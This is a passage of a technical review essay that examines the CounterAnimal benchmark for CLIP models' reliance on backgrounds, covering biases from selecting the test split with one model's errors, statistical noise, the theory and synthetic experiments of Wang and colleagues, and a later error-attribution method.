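| Model | CounterAnimal | CounterAnimal-I |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet (selected CounterAnimal-I) | 15.37 | 27.74 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP, OpenAI | 23.32 | 18.34 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 9.99 | 18.42 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP, LAION-400M | 20.94 | 20.49 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 15.48 | 22.85 |
| ViT-B/32, CLIP, LAION-400M (selected CounterAnimal) | 30.18 | 19.71 |
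| Average of 15 ImageNet-trained models | 13.95 | 21.90 |
| Average of 28 CLIP models | 17.13 | 15.72 |

All 15 ImageNet-trained models have a larger drop on CounterAnimal-I than on CounterAnimal, by 8 points on average. The CLIP models' average drop is 1.4 points smaller on CounterAnimal-I, though 11 of the 28 have a larger drop there.

The reversal is clearer among models with equal accuracy on the easy photos. On CounterAnimal-I, the ImageNet-trained ConvNeXt-S and the CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B both recognise 88.87% of the easy photos, but the CLIP model recognises 77.06% of the hard ones and ConvNeXt-S 73.86%. The ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet leads the CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on DFN-2B by 4.37 points on CounterAnimal's hard photos. On CounterAnimal-I's hard photos it trails by 2.11 points, despite being slightly more accurate on the easy ones.

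On CounterAnimal-I, all 28 CLIP models lie above a line refitted to the ImageNet-trained models without the ResNet-50 that selected the split, by about 7 points on average. On CounterAnimal, the CLIP models other than the selecting one averaged 2.2 points below the line. If each selection penalised its own kind of model by the same amount, a neutral split would put the CLIP models 2 to 3 points ahead. This is only a rough estimate, because the two penalties may not be equal. Still, the comparison shows that CounterAnimal alone isn't enough to determine which kind of model copes better with backgrounds.

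### Shortcuts or selection

Wang and colleagues expected the reversal because LAION and ImageNet contain different photos, so models trained on them should learn different shortcuts. A split picked with a CLIP model should expose CLIP's shortcuts, and one picked with a ResNet-50 should expose those learned from ImageNet. They take the result as evidence that their procedure works for any kind of model.

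An alternative explanation is that each kind of model scores worse on a split chosen using the errors of that kind of model, whatever it learned about backgrounds. Models of the same kind tend to fail on the same photos, for instance because they confuse the same two species. When one of them is used to pick the split, backgrounds with many such photos go in the hard group, and similar models do badly there too.

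The CLIP results fit the shortcut explanation only partly. If CounterAnimal captured shortcuts from LAION-400M and CounterAnimal-I captured shortcuts from ImageNet, other models trained on LAION-400M should have clearly larger drops on CounterAnimal than on CounterAnimal-I. But the drops are nearly the same for ViT-B/16 (20.94 points on CounterAnimal and 20.49 on CounterAnimal-I) and ViT-L/14 (17.59 and 17.11). Only ConvNeXt-B has a clearly larger drop on CounterAnimal, by 9 or 10 points.

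Sharing a backbone with the selecting model seems to matter at least as much. The three other CLIP ViT-B/32 models at the standard resolution, each trained on a different dataset (OpenAI's data, LAION-2B or DataComp-1B), drop 2.6 to 4.5 points more on CounterAnimal than on CounterAnimal-I.

Wang and colleagues also write in the main text that CounterAnimal captures spurious features unique to CLIP models. The results on CounterAnimal-I don't support "unique", because backgrounds picked with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 lowered CLIP models' accuracy almost as much as those picked with another CLIP model. One possible reason is that web data contains most of the correlations in ImageNet plus some of its own. Another is that the ResNet-50 picked backgrounds where the animals are hard to see, which would lower every model's accuracy.

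Both explanations could be true at once, and three further tests would help to separate them:

- **New photos.** Researchers could choose the backgrounds with half of the photos and score the models on the other half. A drop that comes from a few unlucky photos would disappear, while a learned shortcut would remain.
- **Backgrounds chosen by frequency.** They could choose one set of backgrounds that are rare in LAION and another set that are rare in ImageNet, without using any model's accuracy. If the shortcut explanation is right, each kind of model should do worst on the backgrounds that are rare in its own training data.
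- **Several selecting models.** They could repeat the selection with several models of each kind. If the hard backgrounds reflect the training data, models trained on the same data should usually pick the same ones.

Wang and colleagues did part of the second test when they counted CounterAnimal's backgrounds in LAION. They didn't count backgrounds in ImageNet or check how often LAION shows ostriches on rock.

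Some test sets for language models come with a check on whether the models used to filter them affect the ranking. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) is a set of Japanese medical conversations that models from five families helped to filter. The paper compares those families with others and looks at whether a filtering model outscores other versions from its own family. The filtering families scored higher overall, which the paper attributes to their including strong Claude and GPT models. Comparisons within a family are more informative, because comparing whole families mixes the effect of filtering with the quality of the models. Within-family comparisons are also more informative for CounterAnimal, where the selecting model's drop is 6 to 8 points larger than those of the other three standard-resolution CLIP ViT-B/32 models.

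### How much chance can add

The selection rule compares the best and worst backgrounds, and some background will come out best and another worst even if the background makes no difference.

Suppose an animal has photos on four backgrounds, 150 on each, and a model's true accuracy is 70% on all of them. The accuracy measured on 150 photos varies around 70% with a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 150) = 0.037

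or about 3.7 percentage points. For four independent, normally distributed values, the expected difference between the largest and smallest is 2.06 standard errors. The expected gap between the best and worst backgrounds is therefore 2.06 × 3.74 = 7.7 points, although the true gap is zero.

That is above the 5 points a class needs to stay in the test set. About 78% of such animals would pass the threshold, and these would have an average gap of nearly 9 points. Averaging over many animals doesn't remove the error, because the gap between the best and worst can never be negative.

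The size of the effect depends on the number of photos and backgrounds. The table gives the expected gap in points when the true accuracy is 70% on every background.

| Photos per background | 3 backgrounds | 4 backgrounds | 6 backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.0 | 13.3 | 16.4 |
| 150 | 6.3 | 7.7 | 9.5 |
| 300 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 6.7 |

CounterAnimal's groups average roughly 150 photos per class, so the middle row is the most realistic. Some classes have fewer photos, so chance can add more to their gaps.

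Chance adds much less when the true differences are large. If the true accuracy is 85% on one background, 50% on another and 70% on the other two, the same two backgrounds almost always come out best and worst, and the measured gap averages close to the true 35 points. The selecting model's smallest drop on CounterAnimal is 10 points and its average is 30, so chance can't explain most of the total drop. It may explain much of the smaller drops, since about 23% of animals with no true difference would show a gap of more than 10 points in the four-background example.

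Wang and colleagues scored the models on the same photos they had used to choose the backgrounds, so chance affects the published drops. This inflates the selecting model's drop most, because its errors determined the groups. It also inflates the drops of other models that fail on the same photos, most likely CLIP models with the same backbone, training data or prompt.

Some of the bad luck affects every model. For example, if the photos of ostriches in water happen to include many distant birds, ImageNet-trained models will do worse on them too. Scoring on new photos would remove both kinds of inflation. This would probably help CLIP models more on CounterAnimal and ImageNet-trained models more on CounterAnimal-I.

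### Signs of overfitting

Wang and colleagues report two signs that their selection fitted one setup too closely. First, when they replaced the single prompt with OpenAI's 80, the selecting model's drop in accuracy from the easy photos to the hard ones shrank from 30.18 to 23.46 points. Its accuracy on the easy photos hardly changed (67.13% to 66.68%), while its accuracy on the hard photos rose from 36.95% to 43.22%. They attribute this to the wording of the prompt rather than the particular saved model.

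The 80 prompts also reduced the drops of the other ViT-B/32 models, by 3.4 to 5.5 points, so any ViT-B/32 would get much of the selecting model's improvement from better prompts. The next table separates this shared improvement from the part specific to the selecting model.

| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Drop, one prompt | Drop, 80 prompts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M (selecting model) | 30.18 | 23.46 | −6.72 |
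| OpenAI | 23.51 | 20.12 | −3.39 |
| LAION-2B | 24.20 | 20.25 | −3.95 |
| DataComp-1B | 22.22 | 16.77 | −5.45 |

With one prompt, the drop for the model that picked the split is 6.9 points larger than the average for the other three. With 80 prompts, it is still 4.4 points larger, and still the largest of all 28 CLIP models. The extra prompts remove only about a third of the excess.

Part of the rest may come from LAION-400M, since ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 models trained on it have drops 1 to 2 points larger than those trained on LAION-2B. The remainder suggests that the selection also overfitted to the model that made it. Another saved version of that model, apparently from the next stage of the same training run, has almost the same drop (30.15 points with one prompt), so the exact saved version doesn't matter. But a model trained again from scratch on LAION-400M might well have a smaller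 drop.

The 80-prompt figures for ViT-bigG/14 are identical to its single-prompt figures, so they may have been copied rather than measured separately.

The second sign is that the drop is negative for some animals in other models, which means that those models do better on the "hard" background. Wang and colleagues give class-by-class results for four CLIP models besides the selecting one, or 180 drops in all, and four of them are negative:

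| Animal | Model | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | ViT-B/16, LAION-400M | 75.73 | 85.00 | −9.27 |
| Beaver | ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 90.29 | 93.00 | −2.71 |
| Hyena | ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 76.59 | 80.00 | −3.41 |
| King snake | ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 17.98 | 18.37 | −0.38 |

The beaver result also fits the LAION search, where water and grass were about equally common.

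Few of the 180 drops are negative, and 161 are above 5 points, the threshold for the selecting model itself. If the selecting model's gaps were pure chance, roughly half of the drops in unrelated models would be negative. All four models are related, though, as CLIP models tested on the same photos with the same prompt, so shared luck accounts for some of the agreement. But luck is unlikely to account for most of it, since ImageNet-trained models also lose 14 points on average on these backgrounds.

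### Other test sets filtered by a model's errors

ImageNet-A is selected more strictly than CounterAnimal. It contains only photos that an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 got wrong, so that ResNet-50 scores close to zero on it however good it is. CounterAnimal's hard group contains every remaining photo on the chosen background, including those the selecting model recognised, and its easy group provides a comparison. CounterAnimal should therefore overfit to its selecting model less than ImageNet-A does.

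Wang and colleagues cite the ImageNet-A paper to defend their selection. They wanted to find the spurious correlations that CLIP models learn, so they deliberately biased the test set towards CLIP. This is a reasonable way to find backgrounds that CLIP models struggle with, but the resulting test set, like ImageNet-A, is a poor basis for ranking CLIP models against others.

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) tests this kind of filtering with AFLite, an algorithm that repeatedly removes the examples that simple classifiers predict most easily. The best score on the filtered data fell by 30 points for SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and by 20 points for ImageNet. Models trained on the filtered data did better on separate, harder test sets, which suggests that AFLite removed real shortcuts, not just easy examples.

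*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) applied AFLite with different filtering models to SNLI and a similar test, MNLI, and ranked the same group of models on each filtered version. Stronger filtering models lowered every model's score. The rankings also changed with the filtering model, which shouldn't happen if the filtering were neutral. According to the paper, a filtered test can be unfairly hard for models built on the same pretrained model as the filtering model.

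Some of that instability arose because nearly all the models scored between 35% and 45% after the strongest filtering, so a few examples could change a model's rank. The CLIP models' scores on CounterAnimal's hard photos are more spread out, from 37% to 84%, so the selecting model is unlikely to affect the order of the strongest and weakest. It does affect the ranking of an ImageNet-trained model against a CLIP model of similar accuracy, because their scores differ by only a few points.

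### Training on the labels used for scoring

ImageNet-trained models have another advantage on both versions of the test, because they trained on the labels used for scoring. A zero-shot CLIP model has only the class names, some of which rarely appear in web captions. For example, ImageNet calls the polar bear "ice bear" and the dipper "water ouzel". If the prompts used these names, CLIP had less information for recognizing those animals.

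Results for some animals suggest that their names cause errors. The CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M recognises far more of the easy photos overall than the model that picked the split (80.90% against 67.13%), but fewer bulbuls (14.75% against 28.69%) and hognose snakes (17.24% against 22.17%). A better image encoder should not be worse at recognising these animals by appearance, so the larger model may be matching their photos to a different name.

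Uncertainty about names can also make a model look more dependent on backgrounds than it is. In an invented example, the margin by which the correct label beats its closest rival varies from photo to photo with a standard deviation of 1. A hard background lowers this margin by 0.5 for each of two models, so the background affects them equally.

| Model | Average margin, easy | Average margin, hard | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop (points) |
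|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the labels well | 1.04 | 0.54 | 85.1 | 70.5 | 14.5 |
| Knows the labels less well | 0.61 | 0.11 | 72.9 | 54.4 | 18.5 |

The second model's drop is 4 points larger only because more of its correct answers were close calls to begin with.

The advantage of ImageNet training is visible even on CounterAnimal-I, where the errors of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 decided the split. That model still gets 52.97% of the hard photos right, while OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50 gets 42.56%. The ImageNet-trained model has the larger drop but classifies these photos more accurately. This advantage can't explain why the ranking by drop reverses between the two versions, because both use the same labels.

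Comparing models with equal easy accuracy only roughly corrects for the advantage, because a CLIP model usually needs a larger backbone or better training data to reach that accuracy. The frozen-encoder test proposed for Waterbirds would be a cleaner comparison here too. With ImageNet's labelled photos as the training set and both versions of CounterAnimal as the tests, every model would have learned the labels from the same examples. Wang and colleagues tested only zero-shot CLIP models, so their results can't separate how well a model has learned the 1,000 labels from how much it relies on the background.

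## Why contrastive training can attach a background to a caption

CLIP's loss falls whenever a photo becomes more similar to its own caption than to other captions, whichever part of the photo causes this. Wang and colleagues built a simplified mathematical model of this training to show how a common background becomes attached to an animal's name. They also ran two experiments in which they created the link between background and class themselves.

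### One feature for the animal and one for the background

Their model is nearly the same as one that Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had used in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* to argue that contrastive training copes better with misleading backgrounds than training on labels does.

In the model, each photo and its caption come from the same two numbers, one for the animal and one for the background.

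| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| y | the class, +1 or −1 with equal probability (for example, polar bear or brown bear) |
| a | the kind of background, +1 or −1 (for example, snow or grass) |
| p_spu | the probability that the background agrees with the class (a = y) |
| z_inv | the animal feature, normally distributed with mean μ_inv × y and standard deviation σ_inv |
| z_spu | the background feature, normally distributed with mean μ_spu × a and standard deviation σ_spu |
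| μ_inv, μ_spu | the strength of the animal feature and of the background feature |
| σ_inv, σ_spu | how much animals of one class vary, and how much backgrounds of one kind vary |

The label y stands for the animal and a for the background. A polar bear on snow has y = +1 and a = +1, and a polar bear on grass has y = +1 and a = −1. The probability that a equals y, written p_spu, is between 1/2 and 1 in the training data. In the test data it is exactly 1/2, so the background carries no information about the animal.

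A fixed linear transformation, plus some random noise, turns the two features into a long vector for the photo and another for the caption. The encoders are linear too, which means that each one just multiplies its input by a matrix (W_I for images, W_T for text). The similarity s_ij of photo i and caption j is the inner product of the two results. With n pairs, the loss is

L = 1/(2n(n−1)) Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ij − s_ii) + 1/(2n(n−1)) Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ji − s_ii) + (ρ/2) ‖W_Iᵀ W_T‖²

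The first part falls when photos are more similar to their own captions than to other captions, and the second falls when captions are more similar to their own photos than to other photos. The last part, with weight ρ, keeps the matrices small. This loss is "linearised" because it leaves out the exponentials and logarithms of CLIP's real loss, which makes its minimum easy to calculate.

At the minimum, the similarity of a photo and a text is approximately a weighted sum of products, each multiplying a photo feature by a text feature. The weights are proportional to the covariances of those features in the training data. The prompt for a class is the average caption for that class in the test data, so its animal feature is +1 or −1 and its background feature is 0. With μ_inv = 1, the model therefore picks class +1 when

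(1 + σ_inv²) × z_inv + μ_spu (2p_spu − 1) × z_spu > 0

The weight on z_spu is the covariance between the background in the photo and the animal in the caption. It is zero only if p_spu is 1/2. If polar bears appear on snow more often than brown bears do, snow raises a photo's similarity to "polar bear", even though the prompt doesn't mention snow.

### Theorem 1

Wang and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives the size of the effect under four conditions:

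- Animals vary more than backgrounds (σ_inv > σ_spu), and σ_inv stays constant as n grows.
- The background almost always agrees with the class, so p_spu approaches 1 as n grows.
- The photo and caption vectors are long, with a length at least proportional to n.
- The background feature is strong: μ_spu ≥ (σ_inv² + 2)/2 ≥ μ_inv = 1.

Then, with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows, the error rate on test photos with a misleading background (a ≠ y) satisfies

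Err ≥ 1 − Φ(κ₁) − o(1)

and the accuracy on test photos with an agreeing background (a = y) satisfies

Acc ≥ 1 − Φ(κ₂) − o(1)

where

κ₁ = (σ_inv² + 2 − 2μ_spu p_spu) / S

κ₂ = (−2μ_spu p_spu − σ_inv²) / S

S = √[(1 + σ_inv²)² σ_inv² + (2μ_spu p_spu − 1)² σ_spu²]

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. The condition on μ_spu makes κ₁ zero or negative when p_spu reaches 1. The model then gets at least half of the misleading photos wrong, which is no better than guessing between the two classes.

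For example, let μ_spu = 2, σ_inv = 1 and σ_spu = 0.5, with p_spu close to 1. The strength condition holds, because 2 is more than (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. Then

S = √(4 × 1 + 9 × 0.25) = 2.5

κ₁ = (1 + 2 − 4) / 2.5 = −0.4

κ₂ = (−4 − 1) / 2.5 = −2

The model's error rate is at least 1 − Φ(−0.4), or about 65%, when the background is misleading, and its accuracy is at least 1 − Φ(−2), or about 98%, when the background matches the animal. It would recognise nearly every polar bear on snow but misclassify about two thirds of those on grass as brown bears.

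The constants in the theorem don't quite match the definitions. The proof gives a misleading background the value −1, but by definition its average is −μ_spu. The proof also weights the background by 2μ_spu p_spu − 1, where the definitions give μ_spu (2p_spu − 1). The two versions agree only if μ_spu = 1. Recalculating the example from the definitions gives an error rate of 81% instead of 65%, and an accuracy of 99.6% instead of 98%. The conclusion still holds, because any μ_spu that meets the theorem's condition is large enough for the background to outweigh the animal when p_spu is close to 1.

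The corrected weights also show what happens when the correlation is weaker than the theorem requires. The other values in this table come from the example.

| p_spu in the training data | Accuracy, background agrees | Accuracy, background misleads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84% | 84% |
| 0.6 | 92% | 72% |
| 0.8 | 98% | 42% |
| 0.95 | 99.5% | 23% |
| close to 1 | 99.6% | 19% |

Even a 60–40 split between the two backgrounds produces a gap of about 19 points, so a large drop does not require the near-perfect correlation in the theorem, at least in this model.

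### What the theorem leaves out

The linear encoders and linearised loss are both simplifications. The model weights the snow by its covariance with the caption, so that weight stays the same however well the bear itself identifies the caption. Under CLIP's real loss, a photo that already matches its own caption much better than other captions adds very little to further learning. A large model that recognises bears by their shape might therefore gain less from the snow, which would fit the smaller accuracy drops of larger backbones on CounterAnimal.

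The model also has only two classes and two features. Wang and colleagues argue that more features would make the problem worse, because a correlation between the caption and any one of many background features would be enough to mislead CLIP. But more animal features could help, since a bear's shape, texture and face all indicate the same name.

The theorem also gives the snow the same weight whether or not captions mention it. In the proof, the caption contains both features, but the prompt's background feature is 0, so only the caption's animal feature affects the result. Experiments are needed to determine whether a real CLIP model learns something different from "polar bear on snow" than from "polar bear."

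The most important omission from Theorem 1 is supervised training. The theorem covers only the contrastive model, with no classifier trained on labels for comparison. It can help explain why CLIP models lose accuracy on the hard backgrounds, but not why they lose more than ImageNet-trained models. Wang and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that their theory gives insight into why the CLIP objective "cannot offer additional robustness".

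### The same model with the opposite conclusion

Xue and colleagues did make that comparison. They set the background's strength to 1, the same as the animal's, and kept the strong correlation. In their analysis, a classifier trained on labels relies mostly on the background, because grass varies less from photo to photo than cows do, which makes it seem more reliable. Contrastive training gives the animal more weight if the captions describe what varies, such as the cow's colour or shape. This effect comes from the σ_inv² term in the weight on z_inv in the formula above. If the captions are only labels, that term disappears and contrastive training loses its advantage.

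With σ_inv = 1, σ_spu = 0.5 and p_spu close to 1, the same calculation shows how much depends on the captions and the strength of the background.

| Background strength μ_spu | Captions | Accuracy, background agrees | Accuracy, background misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | describe the individual animal | 93% | 69% |
| 1 | only give its class | 96% | 50% |
| 2 | describe the individual animal | 99.6% | 19% |
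| 2 | only give its class | over 99.9% | 2% |

Descriptive captions help at both background strengths, but they can't compensate for a background twice as strong as the animal. The two papers contradict each other less than you'd expect from their titles. Even in Xue and colleagues' version, where the background is no stronger than the animal, the contrastive model loses 24 points when the background is misleading. They claim that a classifier trained on labels would do worse.

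Nobody has measured μ_spu for real photos, and it probably differs between animals. It would be high for a distant flamingo in a wide stretch of water and low for a close-up of a toad. Xue and colleagues' argument is weaker on captions, because web captions rarely describe an animal in detail. A photo with the alt-text "polar bear" is much closer to their label-only case, in which contrastive training has no advantage.

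Xue and colleagues describe another way captions can help. Suppose every photo labelled "tree" shows green leaves, but a photo of a wolf has a bare tree in the background and the caption mentions it. A contrastive model can learn from the wolf photo that trees don't need leaves, while a classifier trained on labels learns only about wolves from it. Similarly, captions that mention snow in photos of other things could help a model separate the word "snow" from polar bears.

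They add that these advantages depend on using CLIP zero-shot, because training a new classifier on CLIP's image vectors brings back the weaknesses of supervised training. If they are right, the frozen-encoder comparison suggested earlier for Waterbirds and CounterAnimal would test CLIP's image encoder fairly but would miss part of the benefit of its text encoder.

### Photos with coloured backgrounds

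To test their theory, Wang and colleagues made ColoredCOCO from nine classes of objects in COCO, a collection of everyday photos. In the training set, 80% of the pictures in each class have a background colour assigned to that class, and the other 20% are spread evenly over ten other colours. In the shifted test set, each object appears on a colour assigned to another class.

They fine-tuned two of OpenAI's CLIP models on these pictures in three ways. Two used the contrastive loss, one with captions that name only the object ("a photo of" plus its name) and the other with captions that also name the background colour. The third added a new classification layer to the image encoder and trained the whole encoder on labels.

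| CLIP model | Fine-tuning | Usual colours (%) | Other classes' colours (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none (zero-shot) | 69.67 | 68.33 | 1.34 |
| ResNet-50 | contrastive, object named | 95.67 | 0.78 | 94.89 |
| ResNet-50 | contrastive, object and colour named | 94.11 | 0.22 | 93.89 |
| ResNet-50 | labels | 94.44 | 5.33 | 89.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | none (zero-shot) | 73.11 | 71.22 | 1.89 |
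| ViT-B/16 | contrastive, object named | 97.89 | 21.00 | 76.89 |
| ViT-B/16 | contrastive, object and colour named | 97.11 | 1.67 | 95.44 |
| ViT-B/16 | labels | 94.78 | 1.33 | 93.45 |

Five of the six fine-tuned models score well below the 11% expected from guessing among nine classes, because they rely on colour and choose the wrong class. Wang and colleagues conclude that neither kind of caption makes models meaningfully more robust than training on labels does.

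The ViT-B/16 trained with object-only captions is an exception. It recognises 21% of the objects on misleading colours, which is poor but clearly better than the 1.33% it recognises after training on labels. With the ResNet-50, training on labels does better, at 5.33% against 0.78% for contrastive training. Each result appears to come from a single chosen model, with no measure of the variation between runs, so it isn't clear whether the backbone or chance explains the reversal.

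The researchers' method of choosing models also favoured those that use the colour. They tried several learning rates, weight decays and warm-up lengths, and kept the model with the best accuracy on the usual colours. Settings that changed the original model less might have kept more of the 68% or 71% that it scored before fine-tuning.

When the captions also named the background colour, the ViT-B/16's score fell from 21% to 1.67%. Naming the colour should have helped the model separate it from the object if the model could assign the colour to its own word. But neither kind of caption gives any detail about the individual object, and Xue and colleagues' argument depends on such details.

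### Coloured digits

Wang and colleagues also considered whether these failures happened because CLIP's text encoder didn't understand the captions well enough. To test this, they built MultiColoredMNIST from handwritten digits, where the only things to describe are the digit and its colour. They replaced the text encoder with a perfect code that has one position for each digit and one for each colour.

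The researchers deliberately linked classes 0 and 1 to red and green. They varied the number of classes from 2 to 10, how often the label matched the digit, and how often it matched the colour. They tested the models with random colours and with the link reversed. The table gives the accuracy on the digits 0 and 1 with ten classes, with the contrastive result before the supervised one.

| Label matches digit | Label matches colour | Random colours (%) | Reversed colours (%) |
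|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 84.52 / 85.10 | 80.42 / 81.83 |
| 90% | 90% | 73.79 / 74.97 | 48.02 / 52.09 |
| 75% | 75% | 65.31 / 66.00 | 32.31 / 36.35 |
| 75% | 90% | 48.03 / 46.83 | 5.53 / 5.72 |

Both kinds of training do badly when the colour predicts the label better than the digit does. Contrastive training scores higher in 16 of the 24 settings with random colours, and supervised training scores higher in 16 of the 24 with reversed colours. The largest difference is about 4 points, and many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

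The similarity is less informative than it looks, because with a fixed code in place of the text encoder, the contrastive objective becomes two classification tasks, one for the object and one for the background. Wang and colleagues implemented it by adding a colour output to an ordinary classifier, so the experiment compares a classifier that predicts the digit with one that predicts the digit and the colour. It shows that a model trained to predict the colour as well can still use it as a clue to the digit. It doesn't test a text encoder trained alongside the image encoder, or a loss that compares each photo with thousands of captions.

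### From planted colours to web photos

The ColoredCOCO results are good evidence that the contrastive loss does little to stop a model from learning a strong, simple shortcut in the data, but much weaker evidence about what CLIP models learn from the web.

The planted correlation is strong because, unless some of the ten extra colours are also class colours, each class colour appears with only one class during training and so identifies that class. Backgrounds on the web are less exclusive, and the LAION search found several animals about equally often on both of their backgrounds. A plain colour is also easier to detect than grass or ground, which vary in texture and light.

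The captions differ even more. With object-only captions, the whole training set contains only nine different texts. Many photos in a batch therefore share a caption, and the loss pushes each photo away from the other copies of its own caption. Web training compares a photo with thousands of mostly different texts, so words that describe other parts of the picture can help match the photo to its caption.

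The zero-shot results suggest that the shortcut comes from the data. Before fine-tuning, both models had been contrastively trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web, and the strange colours lowered their scores by less than 2 points. The models had not learned to link objects with these artificial colours because web photos don't consistently pair them, whereas web photos do pair polar bears with snow. A closer test of the theory would be to train CLIP models from scratch on web photos and captions, varying only how often certain animals appear on certain backgrounds, and compare them with classifiers trained on the same photos.

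### Other theory and comparisons

Most other studies favour contrastive training, although each compares it with something different. *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift* (2023) proves that contrastive learning picks up both the invariant and the spurious feature but amplifies the invariant one relative to the other, provided the spurious feature is noisy enough in the data from the new setting. Photos of animals on many backgrounds could meet that condition, but a collection that shows polar bears almost only on snow would not.

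*On the Comparison between Multi-modal and Single-modal Contrastive Learning* (2024) combines theory with an experiment on coloured digits, where the link between digit and colour is reversed at test time. Contrastive training on images and text reached 82.13% accuracy, against 12.68% for SimCLR, which learns from images alone by matching altered versions of the same picture. Text can therefore help a great deal, but this comparison is with another contrastive method rather than a classifier trained on labels.

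*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) makes the most direct comparison with supervised training. It trained both kinds of model on the same mixtures of pictures in different styles, such as sketches, paintings and clipart. The CLIP models were slightly more robust throughout, possibly because of their richer captions, though the supervised models sometimes did about as well when a whole style was missing from training. This small advantage may not carry over to backgrounds, because these shifts are in style, but it is evidence against the claim that the contrastive objective can never add robustness.

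*From What to How* (2025) traced confident ImageNet predictions to components inside already trained CLIP models and found more than 220 failure cases, including spurious visual correlations and class names with two meanings, such as "crane". CLIP separated real members of a class from misleading pictures better than linear classifiers did when the problem was a spurious correlation, and larger CLIP models did better than smaller ones. CLIP did much worse when the problem was an ambiguous name or text in the picture. Some of the misleading pictures came from a list of one dataset's known artifacts. If that dataset was ImageNet, the comparison favours CLIP for the same reason that ImageNet-A does.

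Rewriting web captions to describe more of each photo may not bring the benefit that Xue and colleagues predict. *SuperCLIP* (2025) reports that CLIP models got worse when rewritten, richer captions replaced all the original ones, and attributes this to the contrastive loss making poor use of detailed text. It proposes an extra layer that trains the image encoder to predict the caption's words directly. The finding is about general performance, not backgrounds, but it suggests that a longer caption such as "a polar bear walking on grass" would not be enough for CLIP to learn to separate the bear from the grass.

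## How many of the errors the background causes

Wang and colleagues treat the drop in accuracy between the easy and hard photos as a measure of how much a model relies on the background. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, object that a fall in accuracy doesn't show what caused it. In one of their CounterAnimal examples, CLIP correctly names a water ouzel, but mostly because of the water around it. In another, it calls a jaguar a cheetah based on the animal itself. Agarwal and colleagues sorted a CLIP model's errors by which part of the photo caused each one, and found that the background caused few of them.

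### How CCI finds the region behind an answer

Their method, Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), needs no extra training. A ViT-B/16 divides a picture 224 pixels wide into 196 patches (14 × 14) and represents each patch as a vector. One additional vector summarises the whole picture. It collects information from the patches through attention, a weighted average that the network computes again in each layer, and its final value is the image vector that CLIP compares with the prompts. CCI measures how much each part of the picture contributes to the match:

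1. K-means clustering sorts the patches into seven groups with similar vectors. It starts with seven centres, assigns each patch to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its patches, and repeats. In a photo of a polar bear, one group might cover the bear and another the snow.
2. CCI hides one group by setting the attention scores of its patches to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero in the average.
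3. It computes the similarity between the picture and the label again. If the similarity was s and is now s_k, the drop for group k is Δs_k = s − s_k.
4. After doing this for every group, it divides each drop by the sum of all the drops. The results are the groups' weights, which CCI displays as a heatmap over the picture.

Suppose a photo has only three groups, the bear, the snow and the sky, and its similarity to "polar bear" is 0.30. Hiding the bear lowers this to 0.18, hiding the snow to 0.25 and hiding the sky to 0.27. The drops are 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03, so the bear gets 60% of the weight, the snow 25% and the sky 15%.

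In the 2025 paper, CCI hides the patches in every layer. The supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* (2026), the final version of that paper, mentions hiding them only in the last layer. The patches also exchange information with each other, so if the snow stays visible until the last layer, the bear's patches will already contain some information about it, and CCI will credit that information to the bear.

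The heatmaps find regions that matter to CLIP. In one test, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the pixels each method ranked as most important with noise, about 0.5% at a time, and tracked how fast accuracy on ImageNet fell. CLIP's accuracy over the process averaged 18% with CCI's rankings and 25% with those of Grad-ECLIP, the best of the older methods. In a study with 41 participants, people preferred CCI's maps in 91.2% of comparisons, though a tidy map isn't necessarily accurate.

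### Sorting the errors

For each photo that CLIP misclassified, Agarwal and colleagues computed the heatmap for the label CLIP had chosen. They used GroundedSAM, a tool that outlines whatever a text prompt names, to separate the animal from the background. An error counts as background-driven if the heatmap overlaps mainly with the background, and as foreground-driven if it overlaps mainly with the animal. GroundedSAM's outlines closely matched existing reference outlines on 12,419 ImageNet pictures.

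GPT-4o then classified each foreground-driven error by whether the wrong class looks similar to the right one. Its prompt contained only the two class names, not the photo. For example, chimpanzee and siamang count as similar, while cat and airplane count as different.

On CounterAnimal, CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photos and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background caused 6.23% of the errors in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard group, or 6.7% overall, compared with 9.1% on ordinary ImageNet photos. Agarwal and colleagues attribute 60.4% of the errors to confusion between similar animals, and they conclude that accuracy is an unreliable measure of reliance on the background.

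The model Agarwal and colleagues tested is apparently OpenAI's. Wang and colleagues measured error rates of 26.9% and 43.4% for OpenAI's ViT-B/16, so the two teams must have scored it differently. Counting every photo equally instead of averaging over animals isn't enough to explain the difference, because it widens the gap between the two error rates, and Agarwal and colleagues' gap of 14.5 points is smaller than Wang and colleagues' 16.5.

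### Shares of errors or shares of photos

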